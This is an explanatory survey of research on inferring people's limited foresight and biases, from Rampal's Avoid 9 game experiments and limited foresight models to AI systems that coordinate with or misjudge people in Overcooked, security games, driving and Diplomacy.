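Every method in the table used a neural network, which plans only approximately. For a person who planned perfectly, learning from known rewards recovered 86.9% of the maximum, while an exact planning program recovered 98.1%. The exact program also did better than the learned planner for the short-sighted person without random errors (87.5%), although it wrongly assumed he planned well. Shah and colleagues concluded that the benefit of learning a person's biases was smaller than the loss from approximate planning. Better networks might reduce that loss. Their test also included no real people.

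To apply this method to the spender, an adviser could watch him play a budgeting game for cash prizes, assume that he wants to win as much as possible, and learn how far ahead he plans. The adviser would then have to assume that he plans the same way with his wages. Shah and colleagues call this a strong assumption, because people may have different habits and biases for different kinds of task. Also, if the man doesn't care about the prizes, the adviser will mistake his lack of interest for poor planning and carry that mistake over to his wages.

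### Assuming efficient thinking, or asking

Assuming resource rationality also narrows down the possible planners. If the man uses his limited powers of thought about as well as he can, he isn't an anti-rational planner, because an anti-rational planner could do better without any extra thought by reversing his choices. But the assumption doesn't rule out the perfect planner that wants to spend, because comparing two immediate rewards takes even less thought than looking three months ahead. To exclude that planner, the adviser would also have to assume something about what the man wants, namely that he cares about his future.

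The adviser could ask the man whether he wishes he saved more. His answer is informative if he is sincere and knows his own mind, but in the formal setting it is only another action. A perfect planner who wanted to spend his money and to say "I wish I saved more" would do both. The adviser therefore has to assume that the man's words are evidence of his wishes in a way that his spending isn't.

People's judgements about themselves also change. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which question order affected how people described their values. They also cite a 1974 experiment by Slovic and Tversky on a well-known puzzle about gambles. Participants disagreed about which choices were rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument for the other side. An adviser who relies on stated judgements therefore has to decide whether to use, for example, the man's first answer or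 the one he gives after a long discussion.

### Shortening the delay

The adviser can also change the man's situation and see what he does, much as moving the prize closer showed how far ahead the woman at the fork looked. Suppose a bank offers to pay for the holiday after two months instead of six. If the holiday is worth only 1 to him, he will still spend. If it is worth 10 and he looks three months ahead, he can now see it and should save.

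Say the adviser considers these two explanations equally likely and, whichever is true, expects the man to act as it predicts 90% of the time. If he switches to saving, the probability that he wanted the holiday all along but didn't look far enough ahead rises from 50% to 90%. If he keeps spending, that probability falls to 10%, and the probability that he is indifferent to the holiday rises to 90%.

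This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the observer in the theorem already knows what the man would do at either delay. A perfect planner could want to spend when the wait is six months and save when it is two. To rule that out, the adviser has to assume that the man plans the same way at both delays, as Shah and colleagues assumed for similar tasks, and that the holiday is worth the same to him whenever it comes. The first assumption is plausible for two versions of one savings account, but less so for a holiday fund and a pension. The second would be wrong if he could take time off work in two months but not in six.

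His switch also fits a man who plans without limit but is impatient. If each month of waiting reduces a reward's value by a fifth, a holiday worth 10 is worth 2.6 to him when it is six months away and 6.4 when it is two months away, so he spends in the first case and saves in the second. As at the fork, a larger reward would distinguish the two explanations. If the holiday six months away were worth 20, the impatient man would save, while the man who looks three months ahead would still spend.

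If he turns out to be impatient, the adviser still has to decide whether impatience is part of what he wants or a flaw in how he pursues it. In the first case, the adviser should leave him to spend his money when the holiday is worth 10 and six months away. In the second, the adviser should help him save. His choices can show how steeply he discounts the future, but not whether he would be better off if he discounted it less.

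## What does it cost to misjudge how far another player can see?

The loss from misjudging how far the spender looks ahead is hard to measure, because nobody knows exactly what the holiday is worth to him. Games with cash prizes mostly avoid this difficulty. Nearly every player wants the larger prize, so the cost of misjudging an opponent is the prize money lost as a result.

In *Opponent's Foresight and Optimal Choices*, Rampal (2020) designed a game of this kind called Avoid 9. Two players take turns removing one, two or three items from a box of nine, and whoever takes the last item loses.

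### Who wins with perfect play

Backward induction solves the game. A player who faces one item has to take it and loses. If she faces two, three or four, she can leave one for her opponent and win. If she faces five, any move leaves her opponent with two, three or four, so she loses to a good player. She can leave five if she faces six, seven or eight, but not if she faces nine.

| Items left | 9 | 8 | 7 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
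|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Player to move | Loses | Wins | Wins | Wins | Loses | Wins | Wins | Wins | Loses |
| Winning move | none | Take 3 | Take 2 | Take 1 | none | Take 3 | Take 2 | Take 1 | none |

The second mover can therefore always win by taking three items if her opponent took one, two if he took two, and one if he took three, so that his turn and hers together remove four.

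Rampal made the weaker position, moving first, more tempting by paying 500 points for a win as first mover and 200 for a win as second mover. Losing pays 50 points, and 60 points are worth a dollar. Before play, both players request a position, and the computer grants one of the two requests at random.

### The price of each mistake

Let *q* be the probability that the opponent makes a mistake as second mover. If the first mover punishes every mistake, moving first is worth on average

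500*q* + 50(1 − *q*) = 50 + 450*q*

Moving second is worth 200 to anyone who plays perfectly. The two are equal when *q* is 1/3, so moving first pays only against an opponent who errs more often than that. (A player who dislikes risk would want a higher chance of a mistake.)

Suppose a player thinks her opponent will err with a probability of 60%, but the true probability is 10%. She expects 320 points from moving first, so she asks to do so, and averages 95 when she could have had 200 by moving second. If she instead believes 10% and the true probability is 60%, she asks to move second and gets 200 when she could have averaged 320 by moving first. She loses an average of 105 points by underrating her opponent and 120 by overrating him, but only in the half of games in which the computer follows her request.

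Which side of 1/3 her belief falls on matters more than how far it is from the true probability. If the true probability is 40% and she believes it is 90%, she loses nothing, because she moves first either way. If she believes it is 30%, she loses 30 points. The most she can lose is 150 points by underrating a perfect opponent and 300 by overrating one who always errs.

Overrating an opponent is also harder to discover. A player who wrongly moves first soon notices that she keeps losing. One who moves second and plays perfectly wins every time but learns nothing about how weak her opponent is, because she always leaves him nine, five or one items, and he can't make a mistake from those positions when every move loses.

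### Experienced players against novices

Rampal's first experiment had 154 participants at Ohio State University. Seventy-four practised Avoid 9 against one another for twelve rounds while the other eighty played an unrelated bargaining game. Everyone then played eight rounds together, in new pairs each time, and Rampal told each player whether their opponent had practised.

Practice reduced the share of people asking to move first from 78% in the first practice round to 3% in the last. In the mixed rounds, experienced players asked to move first significantly more often against novices than against one another, giving up a certain win for a chance at the larger prize.

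The experienced first movers could in principle have been acting out of generosity, a possibility that made earlier research hard to interpret. In 2009, Palacios-Huerta and Volij reported that people played the centipede game differently against students than against chess experts. Both players in that game can gain by passing a growing sum back and forth, so a person may keep passing because she expects the other to cooperate rather than to blunder. Avoid 9, by contrast, has only one winner, and when an opponent's mistake gave experienced first movers the chance to win, they took it all fifteen times.

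Experienced players gained little by exploiting novices. In the first two mixed rounds, they averaged 216 points against novices when they moved first and 194 when they moved second. If they punished every mistake, an average of 216 means that novices erred in about 37% of games, barely above the threshold. The experienced players' estimate of the novices was therefore roughly right at first, but it became outdated as the novices improved, and over the remaining rounds they scored more by moving second. They asked to move first less often as the session went on, but in the third and fourth mixed rounds they were still significantly more likely to do so against novices.

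### Judging an opponent by an earlier game

In the second experiment, 48 experienced players and 54 novices played a version with thirteen items. Rampal no longer told players which opponents had practised. Instead, everyone began each round by playing a similar game against a computer that never made mistakes, which they could beat only by moving second and playing perfectly. Experienced players then saw how their next human opponent had done against the computer.

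They asked to move first significantly more often if the opponent had lost to it. This time the inference was profitable, as moving first against such opponents earned more on average than moving second over the six mixed rounds. The players who had done best in practice seemed to respond most to this information, though the evidence for this is weak.

A player might lose to the computer on purpose to look weak. Rampal set the prizes so that doing so would forfeit 450 points, more than the player could gain from it in the next game. When players give up little by feigning weakness, a past mistake is less reliable evidence of short foresight.

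Rampal also cautions that the experienced players had made the same mistakes a few rounds earlier, which may have helped them predict the novices. The results may not apply to experts who never struggled with the game. The study is a working paper that Rampal (2023) listed as under revision.

Bargaining experiments offer some independent support. *Detecting Failures of Backward Induction* (Johnson, Camerer and colleagues, 2002) recorded which information people looked up while they bargained over several rounds, and found they looked only a little way ahead. The average offer was $2.11, which is more than perfect reasoners would offer. A concern for fairness can't explain most of that gap, because offers to robots were only a little lower than offers to people. When people trained in backward induction bargained with untrained people, offers ended up halfway between $2.11 and the offer perfect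 reasoners would make.

### Models without a horizon

Predicting whether a player will move first in Avoid 9 requires an account of the mistakes she expects her opponent to make. Several standard accounts of such mistakes don't limit foresight at all.

In the level-k model, a level-0 player chooses at random, and a player at each higher level makes the best reply to the level just below. A level-1 player in Avoid 9 asks to move first, because she expects a random opponent to blunder. A level-2 player asks to move second, because she expects a level-1 opponent, who would make no mistakes as second mover. Players at higher levels also ask to move second.

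The cognitive hierarchy model, which Camerer, Ho and Chong introduced in 2004, lets each player expect a mixture of all the levels below her own. If *f*(*h*) is the share of people at level *h*, a level-*k* player gives an opponent of level *h* the probability

*f*(*h*) / [*f*(0) + *f*(1) + … + *f*(*k* − 1)]

This can reverse the prediction. If there are as many level-0 players as level-1 players, a level-2 player thinks that half of her opponents choose at random. A random second mover can face two decisions, each with one right answer out of three, so he gets both right with a probability of only 1/9. The level-2 player therefore expects her opponent to make a mistake in about 44% of games (half of 8/9) and asks to move first. Lin (2024) has since extended the cognitive hierarchy to games with several stages.

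Quantal response equilibrium instead assumes that everyone chooses by the Boltzmann formula, with *λ* in place of *β*. An action's value is the payoff a player expects from it, given that everyone, including herself at later turns, will keep choosing by the same formula. In equilibrium, all these expectations are correct. Chakraborty and Kendall's "noisy self" model applies a similar idea to a person's forecast of her own later choices.

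### Limited foresight equilibrium

*Limited Foresight Equilibrium* (Rampal, 2022) models games in which players' foresight varies. Each player can see a certain number of stages ahead from each move, but is unsure how far her opponent can see and revises her beliefs about this as the game goes on.

Rampal used three types of player in the experiments. When a player can't see how a line of play ends, she values it at the midpoint between the best and worst results that might follow.

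- **No foresight.** This player considers only her immediate move. As first mover with eight items left, she values every move at (500 + 50)/2 = 275, so she picks one at random. With four or fewer left, she can see that one move wins outright, and she makes it.
- **Nearly full foresight.** This player makes no mistakes once the order of play is settled. But when she chooses her position, she can't yet see that the second mover always wins. She compares a midpoint of 275 for moving first with 125 for moving second, and asks to move first.
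- **Full foresight.** This player understands the whole game and asks herself how likely her opponent is to have no foresight.

An opponent with no foresight who moves second has a 2/3 probability of erring, because he has one chance to go wrong and only one of his three options is right. The player with full foresight needs him to err at least 1/3 of the time to justify moving first, so she should do so if she thinks there is at least a 1/2 probability that her opponent is of this type. With thirteen items, he has two chances to go wrong and an 8/9 probability of erring, which lowers the threshold to 3/8.

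Rampal estimated from the second experiment that 12% of players had no foresight, 38% had nearly full foresight and 50% had full foresight. The model has them beating the computer one time in 18, half the time and always, respectively. If an opponent has lost to the computer, the probability that he has no foresight is

(17/18 × 0.12) / (17/18 × 0.12 + 1/2 × 0.38) ≈ 37%

If the opponent has won, the figure is 1%. The 37% after a loss is so close to the threshold that rounding determines which side it falls on. In Rampal's fitted model, the player with full foresight moves first after an opponent's loss and second after a win. With slightly different estimates, she would always move second.

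Misjudging an opponent's foresight by one step can lose a player 300 points, as much as the worst error in the earlier calculation. Against an opponent with no foresight, all three of the first mover's opening moves are worth 350 points on average. But if the opponent can see her next reply, he knows not to leave her three or four items, so he always finds the right move with six left. If she starts by taking three, he faces six items and she gets 50. If she starts by taking one, he faces eight, still errs with a probability of 2/3, and she averages 350.

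In the experiments, people in losing positions did prefer to take one item, as though they wanted to keep their opponents far from the end. But they also did so more than half the time with five items left, when they had no reason to under the model.

### What the pattern of mistakes shows

In both experiments, mistakes became rarer as the box emptied. The table compares the error rates in the first experiment with those that each account implies for a single player. The last row applies to a second mover and uses Rampal's estimate of *λ* for novices, 0.016.

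| Items left | 8 | 7 | 6 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novices, first four rounds | 21% | 24% | 14% | 6% | 4% | 0% |
| All players, all rounds | 11% | 12% | 8% | 2% | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| Level 0 | 67% | 67% | 67% | 67% | 67% | 50% |
| No foresight | 67% | 67% | 67% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Quantal response | 20% | 20% | 20% | 15% | 15% | 8% |

Most players in the experiments understood the game, so the important measure is how the error rate changes along each row. A level-0 player is nearly as likely to err with two items left as with eight. Quantal response correctly predicts fewer errors as the items run out, because an early mistake does less harm if the opponent might make one too, but its error rate falls too slowly. The player with no foresight stops making mistakes at about the point where real players almost stop.

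People who err early often lose their chance of a winning position later, so those who reach one near the end tend to be the better players, which could explain part of the drop. Rampal's formal comparison allows for this because it scores each model on whole games. The scores below are log-likelihoods, and a score closer to zero means the model gave a higher probability to what people did.

| Model | First experiment (first three mixed rounds) | Second experiment |
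|---|---|---|
| Limited foresight equilibrium | −924 | −944 |
| Cognitive hierarchy (flexible version) | −941 | −970 |
| Level-k | −947 | −1,112 |
| Quantal response equilibrium | −949 | −1,489 |

The version of level-k that Rampal tested does badly because its level-0 players exist only in other players' beliefs, so nobody should ever make a mistake. Yet 13% of the observations in the first experiment and 57% in the second included a mistake, which the model could explain only with an added error term. The cognitive hierarchy model allows real level-0 players and does much better.

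The evidence that limited foresight outperforms its best rivals is weaker. Its advantage over quantal response in the first experiment was not significant at the 5% level, nor was its advantage over the cognitive hierarchy in the second. Quantal response fitted the first experiment's games between two novices better, but it could not fully explain the second experiment because it has no rule for learning from an opponent's earlier result. Rampal devised the limited foresight model as well as testing it, but an independent working paper by Mantovani (2016), which Rampal cites, also reports limited backward induction in a modified game of this type.

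### What counts beyond the horizon

Models of limited foresight differ in how they treat payoffs beyond the horizon. In the one that Philippe Jehiel proposed in 1995, a player ignores them. Jehiel (1998), in *Learning to Play Limited Forecast Equilibria*, sets out the model for two players who alternate moves indefinitely and receive a payoff in every period. A player with a horizon of *n* forecasts the next *n* moves after her own and chooses the action that maximises

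*u*<sub>0</sub> + *δu*<sub>1</sub> + … + *δ*<sup>*n*</sup>*u*<sub>*n*</sub>

where the *u* terms are her forecast payoffs and *δ* is her discount factor. With *n* at zero, she considers only the current payoff.

In equilibrium her forecasts within the horizon are correct, even for moves that nobody makes. Jehiel proves that players can learn such forecasts. If they occasionally make random mistakes and keep revising which forecasts they find plausible, they almost surely reach this kind of equilibrium as the mistakes become rare. The model therefore describes people who know what their opponents will do next but not what will happen much later. It can't measure how much a player loses by misjudging an opponent, because nobody misjudges an opponent in equilibrium.

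Short horizons can even help both players. *Limited Foresight May Force Cooperation* (Jehiel, 2001) shows that they sometimes lead to cooperation in a version of the repeated prisoner's dilemma where how a player assesses later payoffs depends partly on a randomly varying state of mind.

Avoid 9 pays out only at the end, so a player who ignored everything beyond her horizon would have no basis for choosing an early move. Jehiel (2018) notes that the approach extends to other games if the modeller supplies a reasonable criterion for judging a limited forecast. Rampal's midpoint is one such criterion, but Chakraborty and Kendall's investment experiment is evidence against using it as a general rule.

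*Computing rational decisions in extensive games with limited foresight* (Turrini, 2018) gives another method. The player samples ways the game might continue from the furthest point she can foresee to the end, without assuming that anyone plays well, and averages the results. Game-playing programs use a similar method, Monte Carlo tree search.

In Avoid 9 this changes the prediction. Suppose a player with eight items left looks no further than her own move. If she takes three, the game can continue in 13 ways, and she wins in 7 of them. If she takes one or two, she wins in half of the possible continuations. Averaging over every possible ending therefore leads her to take three, which is the right move, and it also leads her to the right move with seven or six items left. She plays perfectly with no more foresight than Rampal's weakest type, who guesses at this point.

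If she sampled only a few endings, she would often choose the wrong move, because 7 in 13 is hard to distinguish from a half. With four items left, the choice is easier because one move wins every time and the others win half the time. Her mistakes would become rarer as the box emptied, just as people's did. The experimental results therefore fit some form of limited foresight better than purely random play, but Rampal didn't test whether people use midpoints or sampled averages.

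| Model | What a player expects of others | Payoffs beyond her horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Level-k | They are one level below her | No horizon, so all payoffs count |
| Cognitive hierarchy | They are a mixture of lower levels | No horizon, so all payoffs count |
| Quantal response | They err at rates she knows | No horizon, but later errors affect what she expects |
| Jehiel's limited horizon | Their next few moves, forecast correctly | Ignored |
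| Limited foresight equilibrium | They may see more or less far, and she learns which | Midpoint of the best and worst results |
| Turrini's model | Whatever she believes they see | Average of sampled endings |

### Reasoning about what others can see

Turrini's model also covers beliefs about beliefs. A player has beliefs about what each opponent can see, about what that opponent thinks the next one can see, and so on. She works out what the last player in the chain would do and reasons back to her own move.

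Turrini's example has three players. Ann can end the game or pass to Bob, Bob can end it or pass to Charles, and Charles chooses between two final outcomes, *d* and *e*. Ann likes *d* best. She believes Charles will notice only *d* and choose it. She also believes Bob sees only *e* beyond Charles's turn and prefers it to ending the game himself. So she passes to Bob, expecting him to pass to Charles in the hope of *e*. If she is right, Bob's mistake about Charles gives Ann her favorite outcome and Bob his least favorite. If Bob does see *d*, he will end the game, and Ann will do worse than if she had ended it herself.

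Turrini proves that the time needed to compute such chains of belief grows only as a polynomial in the number of positions. This result is about computers, and Turrini reports no experiments on whether people reason this way.

A player who uses ordinary lookahead search treats her opponent as less far-sighted than she is. *On the Implications of Lookahead Search in Game Playing* (Mirrokni, Thain and Vetta, 2018) studies players who search *k* moves ahead. A player who searches two moves ahead has only one move left in her search when she reaches her opponent's turn, so she predicts his move as if he searched one move ahead. If he also searches two, his move may surprise her, because players with equal foresight each underestimate the other's.

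How foresight affects the group depends on the game. When two firms decide how much to produce, looking two moves ahead instead of one raises output by 12.5% and the total benefit to society by 5.5%, but looking further than two moves ahead is worse for society. In some resource-sharing games, extra foresight can make the result arbitrarily bad. If only one player sees further, she may lead while the other follows. Kroer and Sandholm (2019) study how best to play against an opponent with limited lookahead.

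Turrini's model has a similar restriction. A player can believe that someone else sees part of the game only if she sees it herself, so she can exploit an opponent with less foresight but can't guard against one with more. The novices in Rampal's first experiment behaved somewhat like this. Although they knew which opponents had practised, they were not significantly less likely to ask to move first against them.

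## How do AI systems fail with people whose limits they misjudge?

In Avoid 9, a player who overrated her opponent missed a chance at the larger prize but could still win the smaller one. When two players share a prize, overrating the other can leave both with almost nothing. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with two small games. In the competitive game, a program chooses the branch that guarantees it 3 points against perfect play, and gets 7 when the person makes a mistake. In the cooperative game, it chooses the branch worth 8 points if the person replies correctly. The person makes a mistake again, and both get 1, the worst result in the game.

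A program can also underrate people, or allow for one limit when a different one is causing the trouble.

### Partners who do not play their part

Carroll and colleagues tested this in a simplified version of Overcooked, the soup-making game that Laidlaw and Dragan later used. The players put three onions in a pot, let the soup cook, put it on a plate and deliver it for 20 points.

Game-playing programs usually learned by self-play, practising against copies of themselves. This worked very well in Go, where an opponent's mistake only helps. When a program shares a kitchen with a person, self-play leaves it relying on the person to do what it would have done. Suppose one pot still needs an onion and another holds a finished soup. The most efficient plan is for the person to bring the onion and the program to fetch a plate. If the person goes for a plate instead, a program that assumes she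 plays optimally will keep predicting that she is about to turn round for the onion, and both will end up fetching plates.

Carroll and colleagues compared programs trained by self-play with a program trained alongside a partner that imitated people. They recorded about 16 games between pairs of people in each of five kitchens, then used half the games to build the training partner and the other half to build a second imitation partner for testing. The self-play programs scored very well with themselves but far worse with the test partner. The test partner's lack of skill doesn't fully explain the drop, because a program trained with that partner did much better.

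Sixty people then played all five kitchens, each with one type of program. The program trained with imitated people scored higher than the self-trained ones in three kitchens and about as high as the best of them in the other two. In a ring-shaped kitchen, the self-trained programs usually went round in only one direction and kept colliding with people until the people gave way. In another kitchen, they used only one of the two pots and would wait beside it for a person who was filling the other.

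### Attackers who choose the wrong target

Overrating human opponents can also lead to large losses if the two sides value things differently. In a security game, a defender commits to a random patrol schedule, and an attacker studies it before picking a target. Suppose one guard protects two buildings, and an attack succeeds only if the guard is at the other one. If an attack on the office succeeds, the attacker gains 6 and the defender loses 2. If an attack on the laboratory succeeds, the attacker gains 4 and the defender loses 20.

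If the attacker is perfectly rational, the guard should spend slightly less than 60% of the time at the office. At exactly 60%, each target is worth 2.4 to the attacker. Guarding the office slightly less makes it the better target, so the attacker chooses it and the defender loses only about 0.8 on average. But this schedule leaves the laboratory unguarded about 60% of the time and relies on the attacker to notice a tiny difference in value. An attacker who follows the Boltzmann formula will choose the laboratory about half the time.

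The table compares this schedule with two others. The second is nearly optimal against a Boltzmann attacker with *β* = 1, and the third minimises the loss from whichever target the attacker picks.

| Guard's time at the office | Loss to a perfectly rational attacker | Loss to a Boltzmann attacker | Loss if the attacker picks the target that hurts most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.8 | 6.4 | 12 |
| 25% | 1.5 | 1.6 | 5 |
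| 9% | 1.8 | 1.8 | 1.8 |

Being cautious costs the defender up to 1 point if the attacker turns out to be rational, and saves far more if he doesn't.

Nguyen, Yang and colleagues (2013), in *Analyzing the Effectiveness of Adversary Modeling in Security Games*, made a similar comparison with 547 people, who played more than 11,000 games as attackers. Schedules built on a fitted model of human choice, a variant of quantal response, did better than robust schedules, which limit the harm from an attacker's mistakes without predicting them. Security experts attacked more rationally than people recruited online, but the fitted model still did better against them than assuming perfect rationality did. In these laboratory games, the researchers knew what each target was worth to the attacker, which real defenders have to guess.

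### Drivers who do not make room

A self-driving car can merge just ahead of a human driver. It gains 1 point if she makes room, but loses 10 if she doesn't, because it has to brake hard. Merging is worthwhile only if the chance that she makes room is above 10/11, or about 91%. A planner that models her as certain to anticipate the merge might put that chance at 99% and merge. But if she is looking at her mirror, she doesn't know the car is merging, so her ability to plan ahead doesn't help.

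The car can instead learn how much to trust the model. Suppose it starts with a 90% probability that the model is right, in which case she responds sensibly 99% of the time, and a 10% probability that the model is useless, in which case she is equally likely to make room or not. The chance that she makes room is then 94%, so the car still intends to merge. It signals first. A driver who had seen the signal would ease off, but she doesn't. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the model is right falls from 90% to 15%, and the chance that she makes room falls to 57%, so the car waits.

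Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018) used this method in *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions* to fly a small drone near a walking person. Their program estimated *β* in the Boltzmann formula from moment to moment. When the person moved unexpectedly, such as by going round an obstacle missing from the model, *β* fell, the range of predicted paths widened, and the drone kept further away.

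A low *β* doesn't show what went wrong. The inattentive driver will almost certainly keep going, but the car gives this a probability of only 43%. That is enough to make the car wait, but it might not be enough if braking were penalized less. The method also needs some earlier sign that the car has misjudged her. If her first surprising action is failing to make room, the car learns of its mistake when it is already in her lane.

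### People who see further than the model allows

Carroll and colleagues found that the program trained with imitated people had a smaller advantage when real people replaced the imitation partner. They suggest this was because people adapt. In the most cramped kitchen, the self-trained programs always carried soup along the same route, even when someone was blocking it. Because people could learn to keep out of the way and the imitation partner did not learn, the simulations exaggerated how badly an inflexible program would do. A program trained with that partner also had no chance to learn that people would adjust to it.

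A later study of Overcooked, *CoGrid & the Multi-User Gymnasium* (2026), found that pairs of people improved from one game to the next, while pairs of a person and a program stayed at the same level, even though the people adapted to the program by delivering more of the dishes themselves. Adaptation by the person alone therefore doesn't guarantee that the pair will improve.

People may also think further ahead when they know they are playing a machine. Teo cites a 2025 experiment by Barak and Costa-Gomes in which people played a guessing game. The player closest to a fixed fraction of the average guess wins, so the more rounds of reasoning a player does about what the others will guess, the lower she guesses. People chose significantly lower numbers against language models than against other people. Suppose the fraction is two thirds and people average 36 among themselves. A program fitted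 to those games would guess 24. If people average 24 against the program, it should have guessed 16.

Underrating people is most dangerous for a program that tries to exploit their limits. Kroer and Sandholm (2020), in *Limited Lookahead in Imperfect-Information Games*, worked out how to do this in games such as poker, where players can't see everything. Their opponent looks a fixed number of moves ahead, scores each position she reaches there, and picks the action with the highest expected score. She assumes she will choose well in between, but may change her mind when later positions come into view. The exploiter commits to a strategy in advance, and the opponent responds to it as far ahead as she can see. The exploiter has to know her depth, her scoring rule and how she breaks ties.

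A player facing an opponent with limited foresight can easily find his best strategy only if she can see the whole position, looks a single move ahead, and breaks ties either by a fixed rule or in the way that is worst for him. His later plans then cannot affect which moves she prefers, so he can list those moves beforehand. If she looks two moves ahead, her choice depends on his next move, which he may want to plan partly to lure her, and the possible combinations of lures multiply quickly. Kroer and Sandholm proved that the problem is NP-hard in all other cases, which means that every known method can take time that grows exponentially with the size of the game. Their program usually solved a simplified poker game with 199 positions in less than two seconds, but had not finished one with 1,935 after two hours.

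How much the exploiter can win depends heavily on how well the player with limited lookahead scores positions. When Kroer and Sandholm gave this player the exact value each position would have if both sides played perfectly, she often did as well as a perfect player. However, in a tiny poker game with three cards, looking one move ahead still left her losing more than a perfect player would, while looking two moves ahead was enough to protect her. A likely reason is that good poker players have to mix their actions unpredictably. Under perfect play, calling and folding are often equally valuable, so the scores don't show how often to do each.

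When the researchers added random errors to the short-sighted player's scores for positions in this game, the exploiter won steadily more as the errors grew, whether the player looked one or two moves ahead. In the larger game, looking a second move ahead helped the player when the errors were small, but made little difference when every score had a large error. A short-sighted player may therefore gain more from judging positions better than from looking further ahead.

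If the exploiter is wrong about how his opponent scores positions, his strategy may leave openings that she can use against him. Kroer and Sandholm consider this less of a concern with opponents who are unlikely to plan around his errors, such as people who dodge train fares.

### A limit of the wrong kind

Programs trained by self-play in Overcooked also fail with partners as skilled as they are, so their failures with people may not come only from expecting too much skill. Kang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking*, trained the same kind of program several times from different random starting points. In the ring-shaped kitchen, a program averaged 287 points with a copy of itself and 41 with one from another training run. In a kitchen where neither player can make a soup alone, the averages were 200 and 10.

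These partners had learned a different convention, such as going round the ring the other way, and were not short-sighted or careless. A designer who responded to the failures with people by modelling people as slower or more error-prone would have missed this. In the ring-shaped kitchen, *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) found that the convention learned in plain self-play suited only about half of the situations in which conventions mattered. Carroll and colleagues' results probably reflect both mismatched conventions and human limits. Their planning program modelled people as moving with perfect efficiency, and much of its loss seemed to come from people being slower than that.

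A program can also mistake a person's preference for incompetence, or fail to allow for the preference at all. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes a kitchen where tomato soup takes many more moves than onion soup. Programs trained to score points all make onion soup. A new program can practise with a wide variety of them, even at different skill levels, and still never meet a partner who wants to make tomato soup. When a person then starts one, the program ruins her plan.

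Even a model built from human behaviour can be harmfully wrong. Carroll and colleagues paired a planning program with a test partner that imitated human players. The program did well when it had an exact model of that partner. When it instead had a model built from different people's games in the same kitchens, the program and its partner got stuck in loops, because the program relied on each prediction being right and couldn't recover when one was wrong.

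Current language models also have trouble coordinating. *CooperBench* (2026) reports that coding agents working together do much worse than one agent given the same total workload. The paper suggests that working with people requires the same abilities, but its result is about agents working with one another.

### Planning for a range of people

If a designer can't tell which limits a person has, the obvious remedy is to prepare the program for many possibilities. In the board game Diplomacy, seven players write their moves in secret and usually need one another's support to make progress. Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, kept a program's planning close to human play. For each player, it looks for the policy *π* that maximises

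Σ *π*(*a*)*u*(*a*) − *λ* Σ *π*(*a*) log[*π*(*a*)/*τ*(*a*)]

where *u*(*a*) is the expected value of a move, *τ* is a policy that imitates people, and *λ* sets the penalty for departing from it. This is Ortega and Braun's formula with human habits as the starting point. Suppose people make a certain attack only 10% of the time, although it is worth 1 more than their usual move. With *λ* at 1, the formula predicts the attack 23% of the time. With *λ* at 0.1, it predicts it almost always. Bakhtin and colleagues gave each player a range of possible values of *λ*, so the program planned for others who might follow habit closely or calculate well.

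Two versions of the program played in a 200-game tournament with 62 people, where nobody could send messages. Both averaged higher scores than every person who played more than two games. A year earlier, the same group had found that a program trained only by self-play developed a strategy incompatible with those of programs trained on human games.

Other researchers have tried to get this variety without collecting human data. In *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021) trained a program with several self-trained partners, saved at different stages of their training. Carroll and colleagues had wondered whether varying the kitchen instead would make self-play work with people. Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*, using a generator that could produce about 10<sup>17</sup>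 kitchens. A rule such as "go to the third square from the left" is useless across so many layouts, so the program has to learn more general habits, such as keeping out of the way. In tests with 80 people in two kitchens it had never seen, the program scored higher than programs trained by self-play in those kitchens.

It also had the fewest collisions with people, who rated it the most enjoyable partner. But it scored lower than the best program trained in the test kitchens, which people found less adaptable. Jha and colleagues suggest that a program that yields to people will lose points when those people follow a poor plan. Some of the gap may also be due to the other program's practice in those kitchens.

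Kang and colleagues trained their main program in one kitchen at a time, with copies of itself and with handicapped partners. Each handicapped partner lost points for coming close to a randomly chosen situation, such as standing in a certain place with an onion, so it had to find another way to make soup. The table shows average scores with partners from other training runs of the same method.

| Training partners | Counter Circuit | Coordination Ring | Cramped Room | Forced Coordination |
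|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies of itself | 32 | 41 | 187 | 10 |
| Several programs at different stages of training | 107 | 166 | 227 | 140 |
| Copies of itself, in many kitchens | 52 | 175 | 219 | 81 |
| Copies of itself and handicapped partners | 168 | 316 | 256 | 160 |

Kang and colleagues tuned their own method separately for each environment, which may have widened its lead. The method also scored highest in all five kitchens when 40 people played with the programs. Their results conflict with those of Jha and colleagues, who found that practising in many kitchens prepared a program for new partners better than practising with programs at different stages of training. How these methods rank evidently depends on how they are tested.

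Practice partners' handicaps have to be mild. In the Counter Circuit kitchen, a program that practised only with handicapped partners scored 69 when paired with unfamiliar partners, while one that also practised with copies of itself scored 168. The score was 119 when the researchers chose which situations to forbid the partners without considering how essential those situations were. A program learns little about working with someone who can pick up a plate by practising with a partner that can't. Forbidding more than one situation at a time also lowered scores in most kitchens.

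A program can recover some of the performance it loses through caution by working out what kind of partner it has. In *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained a program in many kitchens with partners taken from early, middle and late stages of training. They also trained it to predict how the kitchen would look a moment later, which it can't do well without anticipating its partner. In a study with 73 people, it scored higher than five other programs, including the one from Jha and colleagues, and people rated it the most adaptable. The comparison did not include the program trained with handicapped partners.

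The researchers could use the program's internal activity to estimate its partner's stage of training, and the estimate became more accurate as a game went on. With people, it loosely matched the experience they reported. The measure is coarse because a half-trained program may not make the mistakes a human beginner makes. Similarly, a chess engine with a shortened search doesn't play like a weak player.

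The program also behaved differently with different partners. In one situation, it held an onion while the upper pot had two onions and the nearer pot had one. With a fully trained partner, it usually dropped the onion in the nearer pot, which saved time if the partner brought the next one. With a poorly trained partner, it more often walked to the upper pot and added the third onion there, so that at least one soup would start cooking.

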